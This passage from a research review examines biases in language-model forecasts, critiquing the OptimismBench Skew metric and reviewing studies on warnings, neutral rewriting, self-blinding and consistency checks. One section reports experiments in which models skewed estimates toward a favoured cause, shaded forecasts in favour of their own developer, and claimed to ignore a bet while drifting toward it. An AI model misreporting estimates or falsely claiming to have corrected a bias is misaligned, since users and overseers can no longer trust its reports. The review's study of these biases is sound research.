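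Translation made little difference. When 17 models answered in six languages, scores typically varied by 1.5 points between languages for the same model and by 7.2 points between models in the same language. The bias has the same direction and a similar size in each language, so a paraphrase ensemble that includes translations would probably keep most of it.

### What Skew measures

The abstract of *OptimismBench* describes a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. These answers sum to 85%, so the Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic. A model that answers 70% and 30% scores zero, even if startups like this one succeed only 40% of the time. In an example from the appendix, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama describe this pair as pessimistic because its Skew is −8, although the model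 forecast that the student would probably pass.

In the additive bias model, Skew is twice the yes-bias, and desirability bias has no effect on it. A positive Skew means the language model assigns too much total probability to the two statements, whichever one is good news.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) uses the same quantity without calling it optimism. The paper studies simulations in which copies of a model repeatedly tell one another how likely a claim is to be true. Imel and Qi asked the small model Qwen3-4B about a claim and then about its negation, reversing all the probabilities in the prompt to match. The two answers summed to 118% on average, equivalent to a Skew of +18. In a more controlled test, three small models' answers also failed to sum to 100% for outcomes such as a token being red or blue. Neither colour is better news, so desirability cannot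 explain that discrepancy.

Cho and Koshiyama also report six models' average answers to the success and failure questions separately. The averages in the table come from a pilot with five runs, so some scores differ slightly from the main results. The last column is the complement average, calculated here from the two answers.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Complement average for success |
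|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Cho and Koshiyama define classical optimism as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure. None of the six models fits that definition. GPT-5.4-mini is above 50 on both questions. Cho and Koshiyama call this pattern "compound overclaim" and acknowledge that the model's positive Skew comes from inflating both answers rather than from optimism. But GPT-5.4 and Flash 3 show the same pattern. Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 are below 50 for success and above 50 for failure, which is the paper's definition of pessimism, yet their positive Skew puts them among the optimists.

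The complement averages are much closer together than the Skews, ranging from 46.3% to 51.3%. The supposedly optimistic Haiku and Pro assign success about the same probability as the supposedly pessimistic Sonnet. These differences are too small to rank the models with any confidence, and no one knows whether 46% or 51% would be closer to the truth.

The same problem affects a smaller experiment in which seven models rated the significance of the opportunities and risks in a scenario. Skew ranged from +16 to +42, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as showing that the models consider opportunities more significant than risks. But a model that rated an opportunity 60 and a risk 80 would score +40, even though it rated the risk higher. The two ratings need not sum to 100, since a decision can involve both a large opportunity and a large risk.

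The paper's stated limitations are closer to what the formula supports. Cho and Koshiyama note that Skew measures consistency with the rule that complements sum to 100, and they advise using it to compare models, not to measure the size of an error. They had no human answers to the same scenarios to compare with the models' answers. They also claim that their paired design separates optimism from acquiescence, but the formula can't do that.

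Skew is still a useful measure of yes-bias. If the bias is the same size in both questions, it is half the skew, or about 6.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini and −4 points for Sonnet.

### One added sentence and a change of person

In another test, Cho and Koshiyama added one hopeful or gloomy sentence to each scenario. The hopeful sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and the gloomy one lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

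These effects are large, but the added sentences, like those about the founder's experience, mix evidence with tone. One hopeful sentence says that a startup has kept several customers through multiple contract cycles, and its gloomy counterpart says that expenses have been rising almost as fast as revenue. Nobody can say how many points such facts should move a forecast. Measuring the effect of tone alone would require sentences that express hope or worry without adding facts.

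The direction of each model's Skew did not change after the added sentence. Cho and Koshiyama take this as evidence that the bias is stable, but good news should have little effect on Skew anyway. If it raises the answer for success by 14 points and lowers the answer for failure by 14, their sum stays the same, and so does Skew.

They also varied whether the scenario was about "a person", "you", or a close friend asking for advice. The effect was below 2 points for the models tested, and they conclude that a tendency to please the user does not explain their results.

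The paper does not specify whether Skew or the separate estimates for each question moved by less than 2 points, and the strength of this result depends on which it was. If it was Skew, the test could easily miss a tendency to please. A model that rates the user's success 5 points higher and the user's failure 5 points lower than a stranger's would have the same Skew for the user as for the stranger. If it was the separate estimates, the result is better evidence against that tendency, at least in scenarios with such mild stakes.

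### Warning the model about optimism

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, since it adds only a few sentences to the prompt. Cho and Koshiyama tested one on a single model, GPT-5.4, telling it that AI systems often overestimate positive outcomes and underestimate negative ones, and asking it to correct for this. The model's mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They report the change as 3.6 points after rounding, and say that it removes about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0.

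That comparison does not work, because Skew comes from the sum of two averages and the mean estimate is a single average. A Skew of +10 requires the answers to the two questions together to average 55, and GPT-5.4's separate averages in the table are 54.2 and 55.5, both above 49.5. Including answers of exactly 50 would pull the averages towards 50, but not below it. So the 49.5 probably comes from a different set of questions or answers, which neither the main text nor the appendix identifies.

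The effect on Skew depends on what the 3.6 points refer to:

| Possible meaning of the 3.6-point fall | Change for success | Change for failure | Change in Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers fall | −3.6 | −3.6 | −7.2 |
| Only the success answer falls | −3.6 | 0 | −3.6 |
| The success answer falls and the failure answer rises | −3.6 | +3.6 | 0 |

The claim that the warning removed a third of the bias is correct only in the second case. In the third case, the model follows the warning, giving success a lower probability and failure a higher one, but Skew doesn't change. In the first case, Skew falls a lot even though the model's optimism about success relative to failure has not decreased. Publishing the two averages separately, before and after the warning, would have distinguished these cases.

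GPT-5.4 may also have lowered its estimates only because the warning implied that they were too high. A matching warning against pessimism would help test this. If it raised the estimates by a similar amount, the model was following a hint rather than correcting an error. A warning against optimism could make a model like Sonnet less accurate, since its estimates of success may already be too low.

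*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that warnings help models in a different task, grading other models' answers, especially when the format makes the likely bias, such as a preference for longer answers, predictable. In a forecast, it is harder to know in advance which way the model is wrong.

### Experiments that vary desirability directly

*Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) varied how welcome an outcome was without changing its stated chance. Its four kinds of scenario were a ball drawn from an urn, an approaching hurricane, an American football match and a match of quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. In the football scenario, the prompt describes "you" as a devoted or casual fan of the Sharks, a neutral spectator, or a casual or devoted fan of their opponents, the Dolphins. A television analyst reports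 that simulations give the Sharks a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning, and the model then estimates the probability that they will win.

The experiment tested four models from early 2025 under three conditions. The model received the scenario with no role, with an instruction to imagine itself in the situation, or with an instruction to answer as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. Each combination was run ten times.

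Only two models showed clear wishful thinking, each in one sport and only when playing Taylor. With a stated chance of 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the football team an average of 66.5% as its devoted fan and 40.0% as a devoted fan of its opponents. DeepSeek V3's corresponding averages in the quidditch scenario were 62.5% and 33.0%. When the stated chance was 75% and Taylor supported the other side, DeepSeek's average was 26%. There were a few partial effects in the sports scenarios and none in the urn scenario. Telling the models that the stated chance came from 10,000 simulations rather than 100 made no difference.

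In a second experiment with the urn, Yongsatianchot and Marsella encouraged ten models to show emotion by telling them to consider human biases and let Taylor's emotions guide their actions. In one condition, they added that Taylor felt "really hopeful". Three models then showed wishful thinking. For example, Claude Opus 3 put the chance of a blue ball at 65.7% when it would win Taylor $10,000 and at 35.5% when it would lose Taylor the same amount. Some models also put the chance above 50% when Taylor felt hopeful but had no money at stake.

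These positive results are hard to interpret as forecasting errors. The prompt asked for Taylor's view, so an overconfident answer may be an accurate portrayal of a devoted fan. This is less of a concern when a user asks for a forecast without assigning a role. Still, removing role-play and mentions of the user's feelings from a forecasting prompt is a sensible precaution.

The null results are also weaker evidence than they look. Every prompt stated the probability, as the control questions in OptimismBench did, so a model could avoid bias by repeating the number. The near-zero effect that Krizan and Windschitl found when people estimated their chances of drawing a card may have the same cause. The hurricane scenario is also flawed because its "desirable" version is still bad news: the user has safely evacuated, but the hurricane strikes where they live.

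More recent evidence suggests that desirability can matter a lot when the model has to work out the answer itself. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so about half of the answers should have fallen on each side.

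Instead, about 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side that funded the good cause, compared with 58% of those from GPT-5.6. The bias appeared even though the prompt explicitly asked for the most accurate estimate.

However, the model's estimate in this experiment determines where the money goes, so the model can do good by skewing its answer. Forecasting that a ceasefire will hold, by contrast, does not normally make it hold. The experiment may therefore measure willingness to misreport for a good cause more than wishful thinking.

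In another of their tests, which is closer to ordinary forecasting, the user names one AI company as a possible investment, then asks for the chance of the "AI bubble" bursting in the next five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini showed a slight one in the opposite direction. The user's stake is the same in every version, so Betley and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's own values rather than to a wish to please the user. Some Claude models showed a similar bias when they read a tweet that only tagged Anthropic and were then asked whether any company would build human-level AI with language models. This second result is harder to explain as a model legitimately treating the question as one about the named company, which it might do in the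 investment test.

The effects of naming the developer were small, and Betley and colleagues designed most of their tests by trying them on Claude first, which may exaggerate Claude's bias relative to other models. Even so, the experiments show that tests that vary only the user's stake can miss some bias, because a model may also favour outcomes for reasons unrelated to the user.

Their findings also give reason to doubt that warnings work. In one giraffe estimate, a figure below 40 million would fund the good cause. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, with repeated statements that it is ignoring the bet and giving an honest estimate. A model's claim to have corrected for a bias is therefore poor evidence that it has.

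Instructions to be fair also had mixed results. Betley and colleagues had programming agents grade answers falsely labeled as the work of different models. Telling the agents to load only the information appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, but not in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, which hid the labels, removed it in both.

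### Why a shift is not an improvement

As in the example of the five mergers, a downward shift helps only if the forecast was too high by more than half the shift. GPT-5.4's average forecast fell from 49.5% to 46.0% after the warning. For a forecast that makes the same move, the shift helps only if the true chance is below 47.75%. If the true chance is 40%, the expected score improves by about 0.005, and if it is 55%, the score worsens by about the same amount. More runs would measure the two forecasts more precisely, but would not show what the true chance is.

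An invented scenario may not have a well-defined true chance. The description of the exam student fits many real students, who face exams of different difficulty at universities with different pass rates. Cho and Koshiyama suggest collecting human answers for comparison, but that would measure agreement with people, who may share the models' bias.

When the prompt states a probability, the experimenter can compare the model's answer with it. Sonnet 3.7 answered 66.5% as a football fan, 16.5 points above the stated chance, which adds 0.027 to the expected Brier score if that chance is correct. But a prompt that contains the answer also removes the difficulty that makes real forecasts vulnerable to bias, so a remedy that works there may not help when the model has to estimate the probability itself.

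Coherence is the one exception, because the gain in Brier score from complement averaging does not depend on the outcome when averaged over a question and its complement. This gain can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations of Skew. If GPT-5.4-mini's answers about real events were as incoherent as its answers on OptimismBench, complement averaging would improve its Brier score by about 0.006 per question. The gain would be about 0.010 for GLM-4.7-flash and about 0.003 for Sonnet 4.6.

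## Experiments that restate the question neutrally or hide the loaded details

A neutral restatement removes the loaded text before the model makes its forecast, whereas a warning leaves that text in the prompt and relies on the model to correct for it.

Weston and Sukhbaatar described an early version of the idea in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023). One model call rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant parts that could distort the answer, and a second call answers using only the rewritten prompt. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this method beat ordinary prompting on factual questions, maths word problems and long-form writing when the prompts contained opinions or irrelevant text.

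### Rewriting a forecasting question

For a forecasting question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Mark the evaluative words, expressed hopes and interested parties in the prompt.
2. Rewrite the question without them, keeping every fact that bears on the outcome.
3. Check that the resolution criteria have not changed. The event, threshold, deadline and source must match the original.
4. Open a new conversation that contains only the rewritten text, and ask for the probability there.

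Suppose a user writes: "Will Northgate's brilliant founder finally raise at least $5 million by 30 June? She has ten years of experience in the industry. I've put my savings into the company, and I really hope she succeeds."

| Words in the prompt | What they contribute | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant", "I really hope she succeeds" | The user's opinion and hope | Delete |
| "my savings" | The user's stake, and a hint that the company has already attracted money | Delete the stake, and state the amount already raised if the user knows it |
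| "finally" | Impatience, or possibly an earlier failed attempt | Ask the user, and state any earlier attempt as a fact |
| "ten years of experience" | Evidence | Keep |
| "at least $5 million by 30 June" | Resolution criteria | Keep unchanged |

If the user has nothing to add, a careful rewrite would read, "Northgate's founder has ten years of experience in the industry. Will Northgate raise at least $5 million by 30 June?" Keeping only the question would look even more neutral, but it would be careless because it would delete the founder's experience along with the user's enthusiasm.

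As an invented example, suppose the true chance is 45% for a founder with this experience and 30% for startups in general, and the user's enthusiasm adds 10 points to the forecast. The original prompt then produces a forecast of 55%, with an excess Brier loss of 0.01. The careless rewrite produces a forecast of 30%, with an excess loss of 0.0225, more than twice as much. In this simple case, a rewrite makes the forecast worse whenever the deleted evidence would have moved it by more than the slant did.

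A consistency test would miss the problem, because the hopeful and gloomy versions of the prompt both become the same short question. A calibration test could miss it too, since 30% may be exactly right on average for startups. Discrimination would be worse, because experienced and first-time founders would now get the same forecast.

A model that rewrites questions can also add its own slant. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, inspected 9,450 prompts that a language model had written for an earlier study of discrimination. In 91% of the groups of prompts that should have differed only in a person's race, other words also differed. In one scenario, a 60-year-old military recruit was described as "elderly" if she was white and "young" if she was Black. Christian and Mazor switched to fixed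 templates that a program fills in.

Templates are impractical for questions that users write freely, so someone has to check each rewrite. The checklist that Zhang and colleagues used for their paraphrases would work here with few changes. The action, people, amounts, deadlines, preferences and other facts must stay the same, every number must appear in the rewrite, and the new text may not add any emotion, recommendation, evaluative cue or rationale.

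### Telling the model to ignore a detail

Christian and Mazor tested telling the model to ignore the loaded details instead of rewriting the question. They used GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Their first task had 65 yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They wrote each scenario with eight combinations of race and gender, and once with neither mentioned. They then measured how much the log-odds of "yes" against "no" for each combination differed from the log-odds when neither was mentioned.

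| Treatment of race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B: mean distance | GPT-4.1: mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version added to the conversation, original still there | 3.81 | 7.25 |

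The first three instructions reduced the average advantage of some groups over others but did not eliminate it. However, every instruction moved individual answers further from those the model would have given without the information.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to forecasting. Christian and Mazor put a correctly redacted scenario into the conversation as if the model had written it, and told the model to think only about that text. Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect, but the answers were further from the blinded ones than when the model was given no instruction. Writing a neutral version is therefore not enough if the original stays in the conversation.

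These distances may be less dramatic than they look. A shift of 3.85 in log-odds turns 50% into 98%, but 99% into only 99.98%. Some of the added distance may also come from the wording of the instructions, since several instructions made "yes" more likely overall.

Their second task, which used 60 disputes such as roommates arguing over washing up, is closer to the case of a user with a stake in the outcome. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts, one labelled as the user's side and the other as the opponent's, and the researchers swapped the labels and the order. Labelling an account as the user's rather than the opponent's raised Qwen's support for it by 16.1 in log-odds and GPT-4.1's by 9.3.

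Instructions left Qwen's bias above 11. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it did not know, left a bias of 2.5 to 6.6. Telling it not to be sycophantic (not to side with users just to please them) produced a bias of 5.9 against the user. *SWAY* (2026) reports similar failures on other models. An instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree with users more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with them more.

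In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) directly compared instructing the model with hiding the loaded details. They took 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned them into statements of varying confidence, such as "I am convinced that..." Two models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and related faults. The estimates below come from a statistical model of those grades. Lower estimates mean less sycophancy, and zero has no special meaning.

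| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Have the model turn the statement into a question and answer it in the same conversation | 0.16 |
| Have a separate call write the question, and pass on only that | −0.55 |

Hiding the original worked best here too. In a related test, rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction, so deleting an opinion is better than putting it in the third person.

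The gain for forecasts would probably be smaller, because the experiment's only remedy was to turn statements into questions, and forecasting prompts are usually questions already. The experiment also didn't measure whether the replies became more accurate, since its questions had no clear answers and the graders judged how the replies treated the user.

Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering with probabilities held fixed. Telling models to identify the chances of both success and failure and disregard the wording reduced the share of comparisons in which advice changed from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both chances in every prompt reduced it to 6.7%, but a low figure was almost guaranteed because this made the two prompts identical, leaving only random variation. The shared prompt always gives the chance of success first, and if that order makes the advice too positive, comparing identical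 prompts can't reveal it.

These percentages are also hard to convert into percentage-point changes in a forecast. In the full test of seven models, the advice changed in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. But 98% of the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the advice switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. A small change in the model's assessment could be enough to change "yes" to "uncertain".

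### Asking a copy that never received the detail

Christian and Mazor call their remedy self-blinding. The model gets a tool for prompting a fresh copy of itself and can leave the biasing detail out of the prompt.

The models rarely used the tool well without help. In the race and gender task, they called the copy in 24% to 30% of cases when told to ignore the information, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Their redactions were often faulty. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but a third of its calls under the "ignore" instruction still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Some calls described the scenario but left out the question, even though the copy could not read the earlier conversation.

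In the disputes, Qwen almost never called the copy. GPT-4.1 called it roughly 20% to 70% of the time, most often when it wasn't told to set the user's identity aside. But the calls often left out information the copy needed.

The researchers therefore wrote correct redactions themselves and gave the model the copy's verdict. In the race and gender task, the final answers no longer significantly favoured any group. In the disputes, Qwen followed the copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. The method reduced the bias towards the user far more than any instruction had, but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. The corresponding figures for Qwen, 94% and 89%, are inconsistent with its overall rate of 85%, which should lie between them.

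Christian and Mazor interpret the remaining gap as partly intentional sycophancy, because the model overrode an unbiased answer that was available to it. But the original prompt, which labelled the user's side, was still in the conversation, so a simpler possible explanation is that it kept biasing the answer towards the user.

Under either explanation, a forecasting system should have a program carry out the redaction every time, rather than leave the choice to the model. The program should return the blinded forecast without letting the model revise it in light of the original conversation. If the redaction is complete, the hidden details then cannot affect the forecast.

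### What a rewrite leaves in place

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) point out in *Framing QA* that a yes/no question has no neutral form, because it has to name one of the two options. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, which don't have this problem, as a neutral baseline for testing nine open-weight models on legal, financial and medical texts. The models answered 55% to 62% of the neutral questions correctly. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question named the correct option and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, did slightly better when the question named a wrong option than when it was neutral.

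The benchmark also included misleading premises. Kim and colleagues conclude that naming a wrong option in the question hurts performance much more than adding a misleading premise. That conclusion needs some caution, because all nine models scored higher with the misleading premise than on the neutral baseline. In the paper's printed example, the question with the misleading premise still names the correct category, which may explain the high scores.

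Restating a question neutrally doesn't remove yes-bias, because a question like "Will the merger be approved?" still names only one outcome. Averaging the model's probability of approval with one minus its probability of non-approval can correct for this. The model can also be asked for the probability of each outcome in a list, such as approved, blocked or withdrawn, though the order of the list may also affect its answers.

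*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) instead uses the opposite framing to help correct the model's answer. The model answers the original question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, drafts a guideline for treating the two versions consistently, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls per question, and the original text stays visible to the model throughout.

The researchers tested DeFrame on social bias benchmarks, using eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one benchmark, BBQ, the model is asked which of two people fits a flattering or unflattering description. DeFrame reduced the average bias by 93% and the gap in bias between the two kinds of question by 92%.

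The opposite framing caused only part of this reduction. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about disability, just asking the model to revise its answer reduced the bias score from 7.0 to 1.5 and the gap from 12.3 to 2.1. The full method reduced both to 0.2. On questions about gender, adding the opposite framing narrowed the gap only from 2.8 to 2.5.

A larger obstacle to applying the result to forecasts is that Lim and colleagues used the BBQ questions whose text gives no evidence about either person, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". A remedy that only makes a model more cautious will do very well on such a test. The equivalent in forecasting is to move every answer towards 50%, which can easily make forecasts worse.

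Rewriting also cannot hide that some events are good news. It can remove a user's stated hope for a ceasefire, but it has to keep the word "ceasefire". Replacing "Anthropic" with "Company A" might prevent the bias that Betley and colleagues found in Claude models, but it would also keep the model from using what it has learned about the company. In the additive model of bias, a neutral restatement removes the slant of the wording and any desirability bias caused by the user's stated stake, but not any caused by the event itself.

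### The missing test on resolved questions

A search found no tests of neutral restatement on resolved questions, so its effect on the Brier score appears to be unmeasured. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) comes closest, with a prompt that has the model paraphrase a question before forecasting. But a paraphrase can keep the question's slant, and the original wording stays in the prompt.

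The case for using the remedy in forecasting therefore depends on results from advice, disputes and fairness tasks carrying over. In those experiments, the researchers decided in advance which detail was irrelevant, but a forecaster can't be sure that a detail is safe to remove. The founder's experience shows how easily a rewrite can delete something useful.

A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to write a hopeful and a gloomy version of each of a set of resolved questions, using the same facts, then have a model rewrite them neutrally and score all the forecasts. If the hopeful wording puts a forecast s above the neutral one and the gloomy wording puts it s below, restatement improves the average Brier score by exactly s², whatever the outcome. For the merger in the opening example, with hopeful, gloomy and neutral forecasts of 66%, 54% and 60%, the improvement is 0.0036. A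 smaller improvement, or a worse score, would show that the rewrite had deleted evidence or shifted the forecast in some other way.

Users who care about an outcome may mostly write hopeful prompts, which would make the benefit of removing the slant less certain. Removing a hopeful slant of 6 percentage points improves the Brier score only if the neutral forecasts are less than 3 points too low on average. A test with only hopeful prompts would also be much noisier than one that included a gloomy version of each question, which would cancel most of the noise. With hopeful prompts alone, if the neutral forecasts were unbiased on average and had a Brier score of 0.20, it would take about 900 questions for an improvement of 0.0036 to reach twice its standard error.

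## Tests on resolved questions: asking for the opposite event and for paraphrases

Once the outcomes are known, researchers can check whether repairing incoherent answers improves forecasts. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. The questions came from GleanGen, a prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees trade a play currency. Pratt and colleagues set the forecast date at 1 August 2022, when 78 of the events in their main question set were open, and compared the model's forecasts with that day's market prices.

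They then asked about the opposite of each event, such as "Candidate A does not become president" instead of "Candidate A becomes president". PaLM 2 gave the events an average chance of 25.3% and their opposites 60.4%. The two averages sum to only 85.6%, whereas most models' answers on OptimismBench summed to more than 100%. If the bias is the same size in both questions, it lowers each answer by about 7 points.

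Subtracting the forecasts for the opposite events from 1 gives a second set of forecasts for the original events. Their Brier score was 0.181, much worse than the 0.122 for the direct forecasts.

### Low forecasts when most events do not happen

Pratt and colleagues suspected that the direct forecasts scored well because PaLM 2 tends to give low probabilities and most of the events did not happen. Prediction market questions often resolve no because each is about a specific event happening by a deadline.

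Suppose 26% of events happen, and two forecasters know nothing about them. One always says 20% and gets a Brier score of 0.196, where lower is better. The other always says 50% and gets 0.25. If we reverse every question to ask about the opposite event, 74% of the events happen. The first forecaster's score then worsens to 0.484, while the second's stays at 0.25. The first forecaster looked more skilled only because the original questions were worded so that most answers were no.

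The same tendency might explain why more elaborate prompts did worse than the basic one. PaLM 2 gave higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale first, and most of the strategies that Pratt and colleagues borrowed from good human forecasters involve writing out reasoning.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that did not | Mean of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
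| Prediction market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| PaLM 2, basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| With news headlines | 0.124 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| A longer forecasting prompt | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| Considering both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.216 |
| Starting from base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| Averaging several personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
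| Breaking the event into steps | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.205 |

A prompt that raises every forecast should do better on events that happened and worse on those that did not. The persona and step-by-step prompts fit this pattern well. The base-rate prompt does not, because it did much worse on events that happened and about the same on those that did not.

The scored questions also have a lower base rate than the full question set. In the full set, 140 of 351 events happened (40%), but the scores cover only the 78 questions that were open on 1 August. Each overall Brier score is an average of the scores for events that happened and events that did not, weighted by each group's share of the 78. Solving for these shares shows that about 26% of the events, or 20 of the 78, happened.

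Always forecasting 26% would have scored 0.19, the best score possible for a constant forecast. PaLM 2 scored much better, at 0.122, so low numbers can't be the whole explanation. Its direct forecasts weren't too low on average for these events. They averaged 25.3%, almost exactly the share that happened. The forecasts derived from the reversed questions were about 14 points too high on average. Lowering all of them by 14 points would improve their score by about 0.020, a third of the gap between the two sets. The rest needs another explanation, such as weaker discrimination when the question contains a negation.

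Pratt and colleagues proposed the Weighted Brier Score, shown in the last column of the table, to correct for the lopsided outcomes. The market beats every version of PaLM 2 on this measure, but the measure does not reward honest forecasts. With a base rate of 26%, a forecaster who knows nothing else gets a weighted score of 0.308 by honestly saying 26%, and a better score of 0.25 by saying 50%. The weighted score therefore favours high forecasts, much as the ordinary score favours low ones when most events fail to happen. The persona prompt is one of the worst on the ordinary score but the best version of PaLM 2 on the weighted one. Measuring discrimination would have better separated skill from the general level of the forecasts.

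The complement average would have had a mean forecast of 32.5%, about 6 or 7 points too high, because it would have removed a bias towards "no" that was offsetting PaLM 2's tendency to overrate these events. By the averaging identity, it would have scored better than the direct forecasts only if the two forecasts for an event typically differed by more than 34 points, which is possible but would be a very large disagreement. These results come from 78 events, one forecast date and a model released in 2023, so they are more useful for understanding scoring than for judging current models.

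### Checking coherence on questions with known outcomes

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues ran a much larger test, with two sets of resolved questions. One set has 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024. The other has 2,621 questions that a language model wrote from news articles, and the researchers used 1,000 of these to compare consistency with accuracy. Articles mostly describe things that happened, so questions based on them would mostly resolve yes. To counter this, a model replaced key names and details in some questions. An AI search service supplied the outcomes, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' own checks.

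The negation check tests whether a model's probabilities for an event and its complement, given in separate queries, sum to 1. The paraphrase check tests whether its answers to two wordings of the same question match. Eight other checks cover relations such as "A and B" or "B, given A". A model wrote the related questions, and most of the forecasting models answered 500 sets of questions per check. They received the resolution criteria but no news.

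OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of the pairs from news articles. A model fails on a pair when a trader could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 from its two answers, for example 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite.

Those failure rates somewhat overstate the practical problem. The profit is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, so answers of 2% and 94% also fail, even though their sum is only 4 points short of 100%. Averaging would improve the Brier score by 0.0004 for that pair, compared with 0.0025 for answers of 50% and 60%.

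Failures don't always indicate a yes-bias, either. O1-mini failed the paraphrase check about as often, on 56% and 53% of pairs, although both wordings ask about the same event. Some failures may only reflect random variation between runs, which Paleka and colleagues left for future work to estimate. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of a system built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, differed by 6 points on average on the same questions, although each forecast was already the median of five answers. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 18% of repeated forecasts near 50% would fail the check even if the wording stayed the same.

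Negation seems to cause more trouble than paraphrasing for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It failed 43% of the negation pairs from news articles but only 27% of the paraphrase pairs.

### Does a more consistent model forecast better?

Across forecasting models, inconsistency on the negation check had a correlation of 0.60 with the Brier score on the questions from forecasting sites, so less consistent models tended to be less accurate. On the news questions, the correlation was −0.36, so less consistent models tended to be slightly more accurate. For the paraphrase check, the correlations were 0.57 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.13 on the news questions.

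There were only about fifteen combinations of model and prompt, so the correlations could owe a lot to chance. If the combinations were independent, the plausible range would be roughly 0.1 to 0.85 for the positive correlation and −0.7 to 0.2 for the negative one. The true uncertainty is larger because several combinations use the same model with different prompts.

The check on conditional probabilities did better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both A and B. It may have done better partly because a model that always outputs 50% fails it but passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

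Even a high correlation between consistency and accuracy would not show that making a model's answers consistent makes them more accurate, because better models may be both more consistent and more accurate for the same reasons. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier score with the error rate on a general knowledge test and got 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites, about the same as for the negation check.

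### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues also tested the repair itself, with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For the negation check, it works like this:

1. Take the user's question, such as "Will the merger be approved?", and have a model write its negation, with matching resolution criteria.
2. Ask the forecasting model for the probability of each, in separate queries.
3. Combine the answers with the log-odds formula and return the result for the original question.

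The paraphrase version replaces the negation with a rewording. Neither version guarantees consistent forecasts. If the model answers 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the system returns about 55% for the original question and 65% for the first paraphrase, which still differ.

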